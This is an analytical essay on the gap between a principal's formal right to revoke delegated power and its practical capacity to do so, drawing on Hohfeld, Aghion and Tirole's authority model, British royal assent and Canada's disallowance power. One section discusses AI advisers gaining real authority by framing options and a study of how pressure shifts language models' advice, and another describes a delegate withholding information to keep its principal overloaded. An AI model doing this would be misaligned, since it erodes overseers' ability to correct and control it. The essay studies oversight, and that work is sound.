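# The Right to Take Back Delegated Power and the Ability to Use It

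## What it means to be able to take power back

A company's board of directors appoints the chief executive and normally has the right to dismiss that person. Suppose a board decides to use the right. The directors vote, the chair drafts a letter, and over the next two days they learn what the letter would set off. The bank lent to the company on the strength of the chief executive's name and would call in the loan. Half the senior managers would resign, and nobody else understands the two contracts that bring in most of the revenue. The directors tear up the letter. No clause of the company's constitution has changed, and they could pass the same resolution again tomorrow, but they cannot afford what would follow. (The board of the AI company OpenAI went further in November 2023 and announced the dismissal; its chief executive was back within days.)

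People who delegate a power and keep the right to take it back may still be unable to use that right. The British monarch may legally refuse a bill that Parliament has passed, the US Congress may repeal powers it gave to presidents, and an official may overrule a computer's recommendation. The legal text seldom shows which of these rights can be used in practice.

In a delegation, one person or body, the principal, hands a power to another, the delegate. The principal usually keeps something back, often a reserve power, which it holds for exceptional cases and normally leaves unused. A delegation has formal revocability if the principal has a legal or technical right to cancel it or overrule the delegate. The principal has practical capacity to revoke if it can carry out a revocation in time and without more harm than it can bear. The board above has formal revocability but lacks practical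 capacity. Economists who study firms draw a related distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over what the firm does.

### Four acts of taking back

People use "taking power back" for four different acts, which the board's case can illustrate:

- Blocking one decision. The board refuses to approve a takeover that the chief executive has negotiated, and everything else goes on as before.
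- Replacing the delegate. Someone else gets the same job with the same powers.
- Narrowing the delegate's powers. From now on, any contract above a certain sum needs the directors' signature.
- Ending the delegation. The board abolishes the post and runs the company itself.

These acts require different things of the principal. Blocking a decision takes little more than a refusal, but the principal has to hear of the decision before it takes effect. The delegate also stays in office and can return later with a slightly different proposal. To replace the delegate, the principal needs a candidate. Narrowing the delegate's powers creates ongoing work, since someone must now read the contracts, and ending the delegation leaves the principal with the whole job. A principal may be able to do one of these things easily and another not at all. For example, a parliament that can quickly bring down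 a government may be unable to stop a single order that a minister signs. Anyone who defends a delegation by saying that the principal can always take the power back should therefore say which act they mean.

### Legal power

The standard analysis of the board's legal position comes from the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918), who divided rights into four elements. A claim is a right that someone else do or not do something. A person has a privilege to do something when they have no duty not to do it. A power is the ability to change legal relations by one's own voluntary act, and an immunity is freedom from another person's power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scholars widely accept this scheme but disagree about its details.

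Every power one party holds corresponds to what Hohfeld called a liability in another party, whose legal position the power can change. A board, for example, can pass a valid resolution ending the chief executive's authority to sign for the company, whether or not the chief executive agrees. Delegation also creates a liability for the principal, because an agent with powers to sell the principal's property or take on debts in the principal's name can change the principal's legal position by using them. Formal revocability is the principal's power to end the agent's powers, and it can be absent. For example, an owner who sells a binding option on land gives the buyer a power that the owner cannot cancel until the option expires.

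Hohfeld also warned against confusing a legal power with the physical power to do what its exercise requires, or with the privilege of exercising it. A landowner who has promised a neighbour never to sell to a certain buyer still has the legal power to sell to that buyer, but not the privilege. The sale is valid, but it breaks a duty to the neighbour. A board that has signed a long contract with a chief executive is often in the same position. It can dismiss the executive, but the company pays damages. If the rules require the directors to meet in person and a storm has closed the airport, they still have the legal power to dismiss the executive but lack the physical power to use it.

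Social ability is a separate matter. A valid act changes the law by itself, but it changes what happens in practice only if bankers, managers and guards behave differently because of it.

### What "could revoke" means

The philosopher J. L. Austin noticed that "he can" has three uses. It can mean that a person has an ability, whether or not they have the chance to use it. It can also mean that they have the chance, whether or not they have the ability, or that they have both now. *On General and Non-General Abilities* (Kittle, 2022) collects everyday examples. The philosopher Alfred Mele is able to golf, but not at the moment of writing, because his office is too small for a golf course. A British citizen is able to apply for a British passport even if they can't complete the forms.

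Like a passport, a formal right to take power back gives the principal an opportunity to act but doesn't guarantee the competence to do so. "Can" also has a looser sense that covers mere potential. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, somebody can understand French provided she takes classes. Much reassurance about delegated power seems to rest on this sense. For example, people may say a board can dismiss its chief executive when it would first have to find a successor, reassure the bank and learn how the contracts work.

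The political theorist Peter Morriss distinguished ability, which is what someone can do when conditions suit, from "ableness", which is what the person can do as things stand. *How to make a difference* (Beisbart and Bovens, 2009) glosses ableness as opportunity. The Fair Start Movement's *What is Power?* (2023), a set of reading notes on theories of power, includes one of Morriss's illustrations, in which a man called Abel cannot get out of a locked room. It makes no difference to him whether someone locked him in on purpose, someone did so by accident, or the wind blew the door shut. Like Abel, a principal that wants to remove its delegate needs ableness, because an ability it could use only under other conditions is of little use to it.

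Morriss cared about the word because people ask what others can do when they want something from them, are deciding whom to blame, or are judging a society's arrangements. Blame is harder to assign when someone has a right but cannot use it. A board that could have dismissed a reckless chief executive has to answer for the damage. If it had the right but not the ability, it has at least a partial excuse, although it may still have to explain how it let that ability decline.

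Other theorists have contested the distinction between ability and ableness. Dowding (1990), in *Ableness and ability*, argued that it fails for a committee member with the deciding vote, who on Dowding's account has neither. Each member has a resource, a vote, whose force depends on how the others happen to be divided and on the member realising this. Dowding (2008) later called the distinction important in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, and Morriss (2012), in *A response to Pamela Pansardi*, was still defending it against the charge that it is redundant. The practical capacity to revoke does not depend on who is right, but Dowding's objection is useful regardless, because a director who holds the deciding vote without knowing it will not deliberately use it.

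Morriss and Dowding have a second dispute, which bears more directly on rights of dismissal. Morriss argues that it is a mistake, which he calls the "vehicle fallacy", to reduce power to the resources people use to exercise it. Dowding replies that there is no fallacy if the resources are measured relationally, since the power of money, for instance, depends on how much money other people have. A right to dismiss is a resource of this kind. The same right may give much more power in one company than in another, depending on what each chief executive can use to resist it.

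Statements about ability also carry unstated conditions. Someone who claims to play tennis normally means on a proper court in decent weather, so being unable to play in a desert sandstorm does not refute the claim. Kittle gives the invented example of Marvin, who can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while one particular song is playing, and Margot, who can do it to any music. A board that can replace its chief executive only in a calm and profitable year is like Marvin. This limit hardly matters for ordinary powers, but it matters a great deal for a reserve power, because the principal keeps that power for the difficult conditions in which such a limited ability fails.

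Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, tests whether an agent has the power to obtain an outcome by asking whether the outcome would come about if the agent favoured it. Applied to delegation, the test is whether the delegate would go if the principal came to want that. This is a little too generous, since a principal would pass the test if the delegate were about to retire anyway. The political theorist Brian Barry used the word "luck" for the chance of getting what one wants without trying, and measured power by how much opposition an actor can overcome, as Lukes and Haglund (2005) explain in *Power and Luck*. Barry's measure suits a right to revoke better, because the right matters most when the delegate resists. A principal whose delegate has always happened to share its wishes has been lucky, and may not discover until their first serious disagreement that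 it lacks the power to remove the delegate.

### Five requirements

Practical capacity to revoke has five parts.

1. The principal must notice that it has reason to revoke.
2. It must reach a decision.
3. Others must obey the decision, including any machinery that has to respond.
4. The principal must manage without the delegate, or without the part of the delegate's work that it is taking away.
5. It must do all this in time, before the harm is complete or the delegate has put itself out of reach.

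Each of these conditions is a matter of degree. A board may notice a fraud but miss a slow decline. It may reach decisions, but only after four months of meetings. Staff at head office may obey at once while those at foreign subsidiaries wait to see who wins. The company may survive six months without its chief executive but fail in the second year. Whether the board acts in time also depends on what it is trying to stop, since it may be too late to stop a contract signed yesterday but still able to stop the next one.

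Strength in some of these requirements can only partly make up for weakness in others. Early warning gives a slow committee more time to decide, and a trained deputy makes it less disruptive to act on a suspicion that may prove wrong. But a principal with excellent information, a quick vote and a loyal staff still fails if the work collapses on the day the delegate leaves.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar list from management theory and cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Among other things, this requires a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention that runs fast enough for the disturbance at hand. The paper also holds that control is not all-or-nothing, because someone can lose it at a lower level and keep it at a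 higher one. Being able to manage without the delegate is not a separate item on the paper's list, but it follows from the definition. One of the paper's examples comes close to this point, describing a farmer who cannot cook and so stays hungry even after the best harvest. A landowner who cannot cook would have the same problem after dismissing the cook.

### Three failures and a converse

An owner lets a manager run a small mill but keeps the right to stop the machinery at any time, using a switch in a locked cabinet. One morning the owner hears the mill running dangerously fast and decides to stop it, but cannot find the key. The owner has the full legal right to stop the mill, nobody is defying an order, and a week's closure would ruin no one. The only obstacle is the locked cabinet, which a locksmith can open tomorrow afternoon. The owner still has the capacity to revoke, for the price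 of a locksmith, if the bearings will last a week, but not if they will last only an hour.

A group can have the right to dismiss an agent, and agree that it wants to, yet still be unable to do it. Suppose seven trustees employ an agent to manage a block of flats, and all seven want the agent gone. Their rules require a motion that names a successor and wins five votes. Three trustees favour one firm, two favour another, and two want the trustees to do the work themselves. If nobody gives way, every motion fails and the agent stays, because the rules don't allow dismissal without replacement. If the trustees could vote on dismissal alone, they would pass it unanimously, but they would then have to manage without an agent while they went on arguing.

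Whether one trustee could break such a deadlock depends partly on whether other trustees follow that trustee's vote. Beisbart and Bovens consider a committee of three that decides by majority, in which all three have just voted no. If one member switches to yes and the others don't, the result is still no, so on the usual reckoning that member's vote made no difference. But if a second member always copies the first, the switch brings two votes and reverses the result. If the second member matches the first nine times in ten over a run of decisions, the first member's vote makes a difference with probability 0.9. If all three voted independently, with an even chance of yes or no, that probability would be 0.5 for each member. A delegate who wants to stay in office therefore has most reason to win over the member whom others follow.

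The deadlock may or may not be someone's doing. Dowding, whose work Lukes and Haglund discuss, warns against assuming that someone must be stopping a powerless group. Groups differ in how easily they can organise, and some fail without any opponent. Lukes and Haglund answer that powerful parties often create or worsen such failures, sometimes without planning to. Their examples include American employers who can prolong a dispute until the workers can no longer keep it up. The cause is irrelevant to the definition of practical capacity, as it was to Abel in the locked room, but it affects how the problem can be repaired. If the trustees' rule is a drafting accident, they can amend it at the next meeting. If the agent proposed the rule and has been privately encouraging each faction, the trustees will deadlock over the amendment as they did over the dismissal.

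Suppose a ruler dismisses a minister by decree. Under the constitution, the minister loses office as soon as the decree is signed. But the palace guards, who depend on the minister for pay and promotion, turn the successor away at the door. The ruler has successfully exercised a legal power in Hohfeld's sense, but only the legal position has changed. Abizadeh describes an aspiring leader who orders people to march and meets a loud refusal, so she causes something to happen but achieves nothing she wanted. The ruler is arguably worse off than she is, because the minister now knows what to prepare for. The mill owner doesn't have this problem, because the cabinet doesn't change while the locksmith is on the way.

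A person can also have the capacity without the right, at least for some of the four acts. Suppose a founder sells all her shares in a company and leaves its board, but the foremen she trained still telephone her before they do anything unusual. The new chief executive orders the oldest factory to close. The founder tells two foremen that this seems a mistake, and the closure stalls for months. Abizadeh's mafia godfather is the extreme version, since his henchmen guess his wishes and carry them out with hardly a word from him. In Hohfeld's terms, the founder has no power over the chief executive's position, so the chief executive has an immunity against her. She can block a decision, possibly many, but she cannot dismiss the chief executive, rewrite the contract or appoint anyone else, and her influence lasts only as long as those foremen stay. The board's right still matters, because banks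 and courts will normally act on a valid resolution regardless of whom the foremen prefer.

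## How the better-informed party comes to decide

The founder could still stall a factory closure because a few foremen were loyal to her. More often, people without the right to decide get their way because they know more than the person who has that right. In *Bureaucracy*, the German sociologist Max Weber compared a political "master" facing trained officials to a dilettante facing an expert. He applied this to every kind of master, including absolute monarchs, parliaments that can vote no confidence, and a people with the right to remove officials. In one of his examples, Frederick the Great of Prussia issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, and his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur. Weber thought an absolute monarch was in one sense the weakest master, because he depends on his officials alone for information, while a constitutional king also hears the public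 criticise them.

Frederick's officials disobeyed him, but a principal can lose control of decisions even when every subordinate obeys. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) shows this with a small mathematical model that builds on Weber.

### Proposal and approval

Suppose the owner of a chain of garden centres wants to open another shop and employs a manager to find a site. The owner cares about profit. The manager is on a fixed salary and cares about other things, such as a short drive to work or a showpiece for his next job application. At first, all the possible sites look alike to both. The model has four steps.

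1. A contract settles who has the right to decide. Here the owner keeps it.
2. The owner and the manager investigate separately. The owner learns what every site is worth with probability E, and the manager does so with probability e. Otherwise they learn nothing. Each chooses how hard to try, and a better chance costs more effort.
3. The manager tells the owner about whichever sites he likes.
4. The owner picks a site, or none.

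If the owner has learned what the sites are worth, she picks her own favourite and earns a profit of B, whatever the manager proposes. If only the manager has learned it, he proposes his favourite and she approves. If neither has learned it, no shop opens, because some sites would lose so much money that choosing blindly is too risky.

In the second case, approval is the owner's best move, even if she is quite sure that the manager chose the site for his own reasons. If she refuses, she gets nothing, and if she picks a different site, she is choosing blind. If she approves, she can expect a profit of αB, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the manager's interests match hers. At α = 0.5, his favourite site is worth half as much to her on average as her own favourite, which is still better than nothing. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping, and in their model a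 perfectly rational principal does it.

Taking all the cases together, the two payoffs are:

- Owner: E × B + (1 − E) × e × αB − the cost of her effort
- Manager: E × βb + (1 − E) × e × b − the cost of his effort

Here b is what the manager gains from his own favourite site, and β is the share of that gain he can expect if the owner's favourite goes ahead instead. The product (1 − E) × e is the chance that he knows and she doesn't, so it measures his real authority, or how often his choice prevails.

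The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the manager's favourite site is worth something to the owner. Aghion and Tirole point out that if he might favour a site that would lose her money, she can refuse to approve anything until he produces evidence that his choice would not. A veto can therefore still be of some use to an uninformed principal, provided she can check the evidence.

### A worked example

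Let B = 0.8, α = 0.5 and b = 0.9, and let effort cost the owner E²/2 and the manager e²/2. If the owner learns about the sites, she gains B but gives up the eαB she could have expected by relying on the manager, so the extra benefit of knowing is (1 − αe)B. She raises E until this equals the marginal cost of her effort, which is E, so E = 0.8 − 0.4e. The manager gains from effort only when the owner doesn't know, so e = 0.9(1 − E).

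Putting the second equation into the first gives E = 0.44 + 0.36E, so E = 0.6875 and e = 0.28125. The manager's choice prevails with probability 0.3125 × 0.28125, or about 9% of the time.

If the owner's cost of effort triples to 3E²/2, her equation becomes 3E = 0.8 − 0.4e, and the solution is E = 1/6 and e = 0.75. The manager's choice now prevails with probability 5/6 × 0.75, or about 62% of the time, even though the contract is the same and she can still overrule him whenever she likes.

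| | Original cost | Cost tripled |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's choice goes ahead | 69% | 17% |
| Manager's choice goes ahead | 9% | 62% |
| No shop opens | 22% | 21% |
| Owner overrules a proposal she dislikes | 10% | 6% |
| Owner's payoff before the cost of effort | 0.585 | 0.383 |
| Owner's payoff after the cost of effort | 0.349 | 0.342 |

The fourth row overlaps with the first. It assumes that only two sites are worth considering, so α is also the chance that both people prefer the same one. The owner then overrules her subordinate when both know the sites and disagree. The share of cases in which this happens falls only from about 10% to about 6%, so counting her refusals would miss most of the change in her control. Such counts are also unreliable because, as Aghion and Tirole point out, a subordinate who expects a refusal may never make the proposal.

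The last row suggests why a principal might let this happen. The owner gets worse sites, but she spends far less effort and the manager works much harder, so she ends up almost exactly as well off as before.

### What shifts real authority

The owner's cost of effort could triple because she has more managers to supervise, even if she judges sites as well as before. In the paper's account of overload, the cost depends on the total effort a superior spends on all her subordinates. If the garden-centre owner goes from one manager to three, each looking for a separate shop, and divides her attention equally, the equations for each manager are exactly the same as if her cost of effort had tripled. She loses most of her control over each decision, but her total payoff rises from 0.349 to 1.025, before any fixed cost of employing the extra managers. Aghion and Tirole find that the best number of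 subordinates always leaves the superior overloaded, meaning that one more would lose her money if nobody's behaviour changed. The overload makes it believable that she won't interfere, whereas a promise to spend her time playing golf wouldn't, because she could always come back.

Urgency works differently. Suppose the owner can start investigating only after the manager has made a proposal, and each week she investigates is a week of lost sales. Waiting a week costs her a week's profit from his proposal, but she may discover something better and earn the difference for as long as the opportunity lasts. Ignoring interest, she should approve at once if her initial chance per week of finding out, multiplied by the number of weeks the opportunity will last, is no more than α/(1 − α). With a 10% chance per week and α = 0.5, she should immediately approve anything that will sell for ten weeks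 or less. If the manager's proposals are worth 80% as much to her as her best option (α = 0.8), the limit rises to forty weeks. A manager with a self-serving proposal might therefore want to submit it late, although Aghion and Tirole note that lateness could itself arouse suspicion. They also mention that outside members of a thesis jury usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only once it is finished.

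Having several superiors can weaken control even when they agree about everything. Suppose two equal partners own the garden centres, and investigating is as hard for each of them as it was for the single owner. Each gets only half the profit from a better site and hopes that the other will do the work. The chance that at least one of them knows the sites drops from 69% to 40%, and the manager's choice prevails 32% of the time instead of 9%. But two partners can do better than a single owner if a little checking is easy and a lot is prohibitively hard.

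Superiors who disagree are harder to predict. Aghion and Tirole's examples include government ministries, chambers of a legislature and creditors of a bankrupt firm. Disagreement can make a veto more likely and give each superior a reason to investigate instead of trusting the others. It can also let the subordinate play them off against each other. If the superiors must agree unanimously to intervene, they will intervene less, like the trustees who couldn't agree on a successor.

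Performance pay also gives real authority to the subordinate. A bonus tied to profit makes him search harder and leaves the superior with less to gain by checking. The paper cites the business historian Alfred Chandler, who observed that in the 1980s General Electric ran its mature businesses through budgets and bonuses, with little attention from the corporate office. The office was closely involved in businesses such as aircraft engines, for which good bonuses were harder to design.

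### The price of overruling

These changes reduce the principal's control but encourage the delegate to take initiative, which is the model's central trade-off. In the example, each ten-percentage-point increase in the owner's chance of knowing the sites lowers the manager's chance by nine points. The manager has little reason to spend months searching for sites if the owner will probably choose for herself.

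The trade-off arises when the principal wants the delegate to find something that neither of them knows yet. If both sides know in advance what counts as wrongdoing, as with embezzlement or tax evasion, more checking makes people behave better without this trade-off.

Suppose the owner gives up the right to overrule, so that the manager chooses whenever he knows the sites and follows her suggestion only when he doesn't. Let β = 0.5 as well. At the original cost of effort, her payoff falls slightly, from 0.349 to 0.345. At the tripled cost, it rises from 0.342 to 0.356. An overloaded owner in this example would do better without the right, because she seldom knows enough to use it and even the small chance that she will overrule him discourages the manager.

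The right also affects what the manager tells her. Suppose he has a file that would bring her tripled cost back to its original level. His payoff is 0.356 while she is overloaded and would be 0.349 if she were not, so he keeps the file to himself. In the model, a subordinate wants a better-informed superior only if β is greater than e, that is, if he gains more when she knows the sites than he can expect from his own search when she doesn't. Weber had noticed the same behaviour in government. He called the "official secret" bureaucracy's own invention and thought that officials naturally prefer a poorly informed parliament. He also described a remedy, in which rulers surrounded themselves with councils of experts who would keep one another in check.

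A principal who wants more initiative from subordinates could promise not to overrule them. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, argue that inside an organisation she can offer nothing more binding than that promise. Aghion and Tirole allow a contract to give a subordinate an irrevocable right to decide. Baker and colleagues instead assume that the principal can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority stays at the top. She can let subordinates decide, but only concern for her reputation stops her from taking that right back.

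Suppose that managers who trust the owner's promise not to overrule them are worth an extra 2 a year to her, and that she will lose this for good the first time she breaks it. At an interest rate of 10%, 2 a year for ever is worth 20 today, so concern for her reputation will keep her to her word when overruling would gain her 10, but not when it would gain her 30. If she expects to sell the business soon, even the 10 may tempt her. Her temptation also depends on what she knows, since she won't be tempted to reject a proposal if she can't tell that it is bad for her. Baker and colleagues therefore find that information affects decisions in two ways, by improving the choice and by changing the temptation to break the promise.

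A superior sometimes does better to promise less. Aghion and Tirole describe one who builds a reputation for stepping in only when a proposal would harm her, and who lets second-best proposals through. They distinguish this from rubber-stamping, because she knows she could do better and chooses to hold back. An observer would usually struggle to tell her from a superior who rubber-stamps, since both approve nearly everything, until a harmful proposal arrives that only she recognises.

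An organisation can get a similar result by making decisions harder to reverse. In what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, the subordinate acts without prior approval and the superior can stop him afterwards, at some loss to herself. If stopping a project loses her 2, she will let a mistake stand when correcting it would gain her 1, and step in when it would gain her 5. Their political example is a president, whose delegated authority others can take back only through impeachment.

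### Advice from a machine

The third step of the model, in which the manager chooses what to tell the owner, matters a good deal when the adviser is an AI system. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to companies that use commercial language models for decision support. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs between them can acquire real authority even if managers keep the right to approve each recommendation before it takes effect. Managers can reject every option the system proposes, but they are unlikely to choose one that nobody mentioned.

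Park adds that the company doesn't fully control its adviser, because the vendor has already trained the model to favour some kinds of answer. To see how much a customer could shift the advice, Park gave four models 20 business dilemmas with two options each. In one, contamination at a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either keep producing and monitor it or halt production. Park asked each question 50 times in neutral terms and 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure, such as a warning that the company faced bankruptcy. When most of a model's neutral answers favoured the more cautious or ethical option, Park counted how often pressure reversed that majority. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini switched in 15 of 60 cases and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 in 1 of 60. Meta's small Llama 3.1 model switched in 20 of 30 cases before the training that turns a raw model into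 an assistant, and in 5 of 57 after it.

The Llama comparison is good evidence that this training makes advice harder to shift. That may not be bad for the company, since many firms would welcome an adviser that still recommends halting production when someone mentions bankruptcy. Park also wrote both options for every dilemma, so the experiment didn't test the power to leave options out, and the argument about real authority rests on the theory.

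Advice can also change how much the person receiving it investigates. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, model a decision maker who sees a machine's advice and then decides whether to pay for more information. The advice never makes her decisions worse on average if the truth can take only two forms, such as ill or healthy, but it can if there are three. Their example is a treatment that helps a lot in severe cases and a little in mild ones, but harms a third group of patients. The advice can leave a doctor sure enough to skip tests she would otherwise have ordered, so her decisions get worse on average even though she uses the advice rationally. Her patients are worse off, but she isn't, because she saves the cost of the tests. Experiments discussed later test how human reviewers actually behave.

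### Resistance and lost skill

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a delegate can withhold information or time a proposal cleverly, but he gives way once the principal overrules him. Even in contingent delegation, the cost of stopping him is fixed. A real manager can raise that cost by signing a twenty-year lease or arranging for suppliers to deal only with him. The model therefore explains how a principal loses control to a delegate who would leave without resistance if she asked, but it doesn't cover a delegate who would resist.

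The model also holds the principal's ability constant. The owner's cost of judging a site is the same after ten years of approving the manager's choices as on the first day, although in practice she would probably have lost some skill. If that loss tripled her cost a second time, the manager's choice would prevail about 81% of the time.

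## The British royal assent and other powers lost through disuse

If a monarch approves every bill, other people may become unwilling to treat a refusal as final. The monarch doesn't get out of practice, as the garden-centre owner might, because refusing a bill takes no more skill than approving it.

### From veto to formality

A bill that has passed the House of Commons and the House of Lords normally becomes British law only when the monarch gives it royal assent. William III, whom Parliament put on the throne in 1689, still treated assent as a real decision and refused five public bills between 1692 and 1696. He refused a bill requiring regular elections in 1693 but accepted a similar one in December 1694. When he refused a bill to keep royal office-holders out of the Commons, members resolved that whoever had advised him was an enemy of the kingdom. They couldn't legally overturn the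 refusal, but they voted the taxes that paid for his war with France and could frighten his ministers.

Queen Anne was the last monarch to refuse assent, on 11 March 1708. (Some accounts give the year as 1707, because the English legal year then began on 25 March.) The bill would have re-formed the militia in Scotland, which had joined England in a single kingdom the year before. News then arrived that French ships were carrying Anne's half-brother James, who claimed her throne, towards the Scottish coast. Her ministers feared that the militia might side with James and advised her to refuse. According to The Globalist's *UK* (2019), Parliament tacitly agreed. If so, the refusal is poor evidence that the monarch could still override Parliament, and Anne was merely lucky by Barry's measure of power, which is the opposition an actor can overcome.

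No monarch has refused a bill since. George V seriously considered refusing home rule for Ireland before the First World War, but he signed it in 1914. By then, granting assent had become a constitutional convention, a rule that officials treat as binding although no court enforces it. The constitutional scholar Richard Albert (2019), in *Los métodos de la reforma informal*, uses the British lawyer Ivor Jennings's test for a convention, which requires a precedent, a belief among the people concerned that it binds them, and a good reason for the rule. Habit or convenience alone isn't enough. Royal assent easily meets this test, since the precedent is three centuries old, everyone involved believes it is binding, and few people want one unelected person to decide what the law is.

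The monarch still has the legal power to refuse assent. As the lawyer Carl Gardner explained on his blog Head of Legal, a bill that the monarch refused would not become law. In Hohfeld's terms, the monarch keeps the power to refuse but has lost the privilege, although the duty to assent comes from convention, not law. Gardner thinks the duty could lapse if Parliament tried to abolish elections or postpone them for five or ten years. He considers this useful because politicians can rely on assent as long as they behave normally, but become less sure of it once they threaten democracy. He quotes another constitutional lawyer, Rodney Brazier, who thought the monarch could properly veto a bill that prolonged Parliament for no good reason, but would usually do better to dissolve Parliament and let the voters decide.

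Such a veto would work only if judges treated the bill as void and officials organised an election that the government was trying to prevent. Nobody knows whether they would, and a monarch who had never refused assent to a bill would find out only in the middle of a crisis.

### Could ministers use the veto?

In early 2019 some members of Parliament wanted to pass a law, against the government's wishes, to stop Britain from leaving the European Union without an agreement. Sir Stephen Laws, formerly the government's most senior drafter of bills, wrote a paper for the think tank Policy Exchange about what might follow. The rules of the Commons let the government block bills that spend public money. If the Speaker allowed a bill to bypass those rules, Laws wrote, ministers might see advising the Queen to refuse royal assent as a last resort for restoring their veto. He thought it "not straightforward"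 how she should respond to such advice.

The argument for letting ministers advise the monarch to refuse a bill is that she uses her legal powers as ministers advise, and a democracy tolerates an unelected person holding those powers only on that condition. If ministers advise her to refuse a bill, then she should refuse it. The precedent of 1708 gives this argument a little support, since Queen Anne was following her ministers' advice when she refused assent.

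The legal scholar Mark Elliott replied in Public Law for Everyone's *Can the Government veto legislation* that the convention about advice doesn't apply to royal assent. He argued that the monarch needs advice only when it is unclear what she ought to do, and that her duty is clear once both Houses have passed a bill. If she had to follow advice to refuse assent, the government could veto any legislation, which would contradict the principle that Parliament can make or unmake any law. Laws objected that Elliott had misrepresented him. He said he had been warning that a government might think itself justified in advising refusal, and that nobody should allow that to happen. Elliott answered, with some justice, that Laws could hardly have found the question difficult unless he thought the Queen might properly follow such advice.

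Anne Twomey, a constitutional lawyer at the University of Sydney, cited a case from 1972, when a British subject named Alan McWhirter argued that the Queen should refuse assent to the bill taking Britain into what later became the European Union. Officials drafted a reply saying that, by convention, she could not refuse a bill that both Houses had passed and ministers had advised her to accept. The Lord Chancellor's Office pointed out that ministers don't give advice on assent, and the officials corrected the letter.

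Twomey also argued that the advice would be self-defeating. A government would give it only over a bill of critical importance, and defeat on such a bill amounts to losing the confidence of the Commons. The monarch need not follow ministers who have lost that confidence. Events later that year make this argument look weaker. In April and September Parliament passed two bills of the kind Laws had discussed, both against the government's wishes, and the Queen assented to both. After the second, the government stayed in office for months without its opponents forcing a vote of confidence, so a government can apparently lose on its most important policy and survive. Elliott's argument seems safer because it doesn't depend on confidence.

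Neither side wanted the Queen to choose for herself. They disagreed about whether the royal veto had disappeared or had passed to the ministers.

### King's Consent

Ministers do have something close to a veto at an earlier stage, over a narrower range of bills. If a bill affects the Crown's official powers, its hereditary revenues, or the monarch's personal property or interests, Parliament asks for the monarch's permission before passing it. This procedure is called King's Consent, or Queen's Consent when the monarch is a woman. In 1999 a backbencher proposed a bill requiring Parliament's approval for military action against Iraq. The Queen withheld consent on the government's advice, and the bill went no further.

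Scott (2024), in *The Crown, Consent, and Devolution*, traces the procedure back to 27 February 1728, when people could still remember Anne's refusal. According to Brazier, Parliament began asking early to avoid wasting time on a bill that the monarch would later refuse. That made sense while it was doubtful whether the monarch could still use the veto, but Parliament went on asking after the monarch could no longer refuse assent. No statute requires the practice, and the two Houses could end it by addressing the Crown and each passing a resolution.

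A Commons committee examined the procedure in 2013 and rejected the suspicion that it gave the royal family undue influence, reasoning that the monarch follows the government's advice. Scott doubts this and has found 1970s government files that support him. The government was then preparing to create elected assemblies in Scotland and Wales. Before Michael Foot, the minister in charge, wrote to ask for the Queen's consent, an official had given the drafters wording to protect Balmoral, her Scottish estate, in case she insisted on it. On 9 December 1976, with a debate due the following Monday, someone noted that the Palace understood that "we must have an answer – the right answer –" by that afternoon. The Queen's private secretary then told Foot that she was consenting only because the bill would require the Crown's consent to certain laws made by the Scottish assembly. The Palace also suggested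 a change to that clause, which the government later made.

The bill failed, and the government wrote a new one for Scotland. The royal estates known as the Duchies of Lancaster and Cornwall asked for protection and got it, although the Duchy of Lancaster owned nothing in Scotland. A lawyer for the Prince of Wales, now King Charles, told officials that he could not yet say whether the Prince would consent. The government protected property belonging to the Prince's Scottish title but not the Prince himself, and went ahead with the Queen's consent alone.

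The royal side won some changes and lost others, all of them about the Crown's own property and legal position. The files show royal lawyers bargaining with a government in a hurry, but not the Queen stopping a policy that ministers wanted. No monarch could bargain this way at royal assent, because refusing it would mean publicly defying both Houses over a finished bill. When a bill needs the monarch's consent, a royal lawyer can write to the government while the text is still being drafted, and few people outside government will hear about it. Ministers can also stop a backbencher's bill that needs consent by not asking for it.

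### Canada's power of disallowance

Albert uses the word desuetude for a more drastic change than a convention alone produces. A rule in a written constitution falls into desuetude when politicians knowingly leave it unused for a long time and publicly repudiate it, so that it no longer binds them even though its text is unchanged. All these elements are necessary. Albert distinguishes desuetude from dormancy, the state of powers designed for rare use, such as the Australian governor-general's power to dismiss a government. Royal assent doesn't count as desuetude under this definition because Britain has no single written constitution.

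Albert's main example is Canada's power of disallowance. Under the Constitution Act of 1867, the federal cabinet, acting through the governor general, may cancel any provincial law within a year of receiving a copy. Canada's early governments used this power freely, especially under the first prime minister, John A. Macdonald, but later ones increasingly left disputes over provincial powers to the courts. The cabinet last used it in 1943, to cancel an Alberta law against selling land to "enemy aliens" and Hutterites, a Christian group who live communally.

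Sources disagree about how many times Canada's disallowance power was used. *Can the Federal Government Disallow Québec's Anti-Religious Symbols Act* (Centre for Constitutional Studies, 2019) gives 121. *Original Powers* (Dalwood, 2024) repeats that figure but also quotes Albert's counts of 65 up to 1896, 31 from then until 1920 and 16 from 1920 to 1943. These add up to 112, the total in The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Disallowance*. The figure of 121 may be 112 with two digits swapped.

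According to Albert, more than 80 years of disuse have created a convention against disallowance, and the political consequences of using it have become intolerable. Peter Hogg, a leading authority on the Canadian constitution, likewise thought that democracy and judicial review had left no room for it. But an earlier episode is a reason for caution about declaring the power obsolete. Forsey (1938), in *Disallowance of Provincial Acts, Reservation of Provincial Bills, and Refusal of Assent*, recalls that by 1937 no federal government had disallowed a law since 1924, and many people assumed the power was becoming obsolete. On 30 March 1937 the justice minister, Ernest Lapointe, told the House of Commons that he did not think the central government could exercise it in a federation like Canada. On 17 August the same government disallowed three Alberta Acts. The Supreme Court confirmed in 1938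 that the power still existed.

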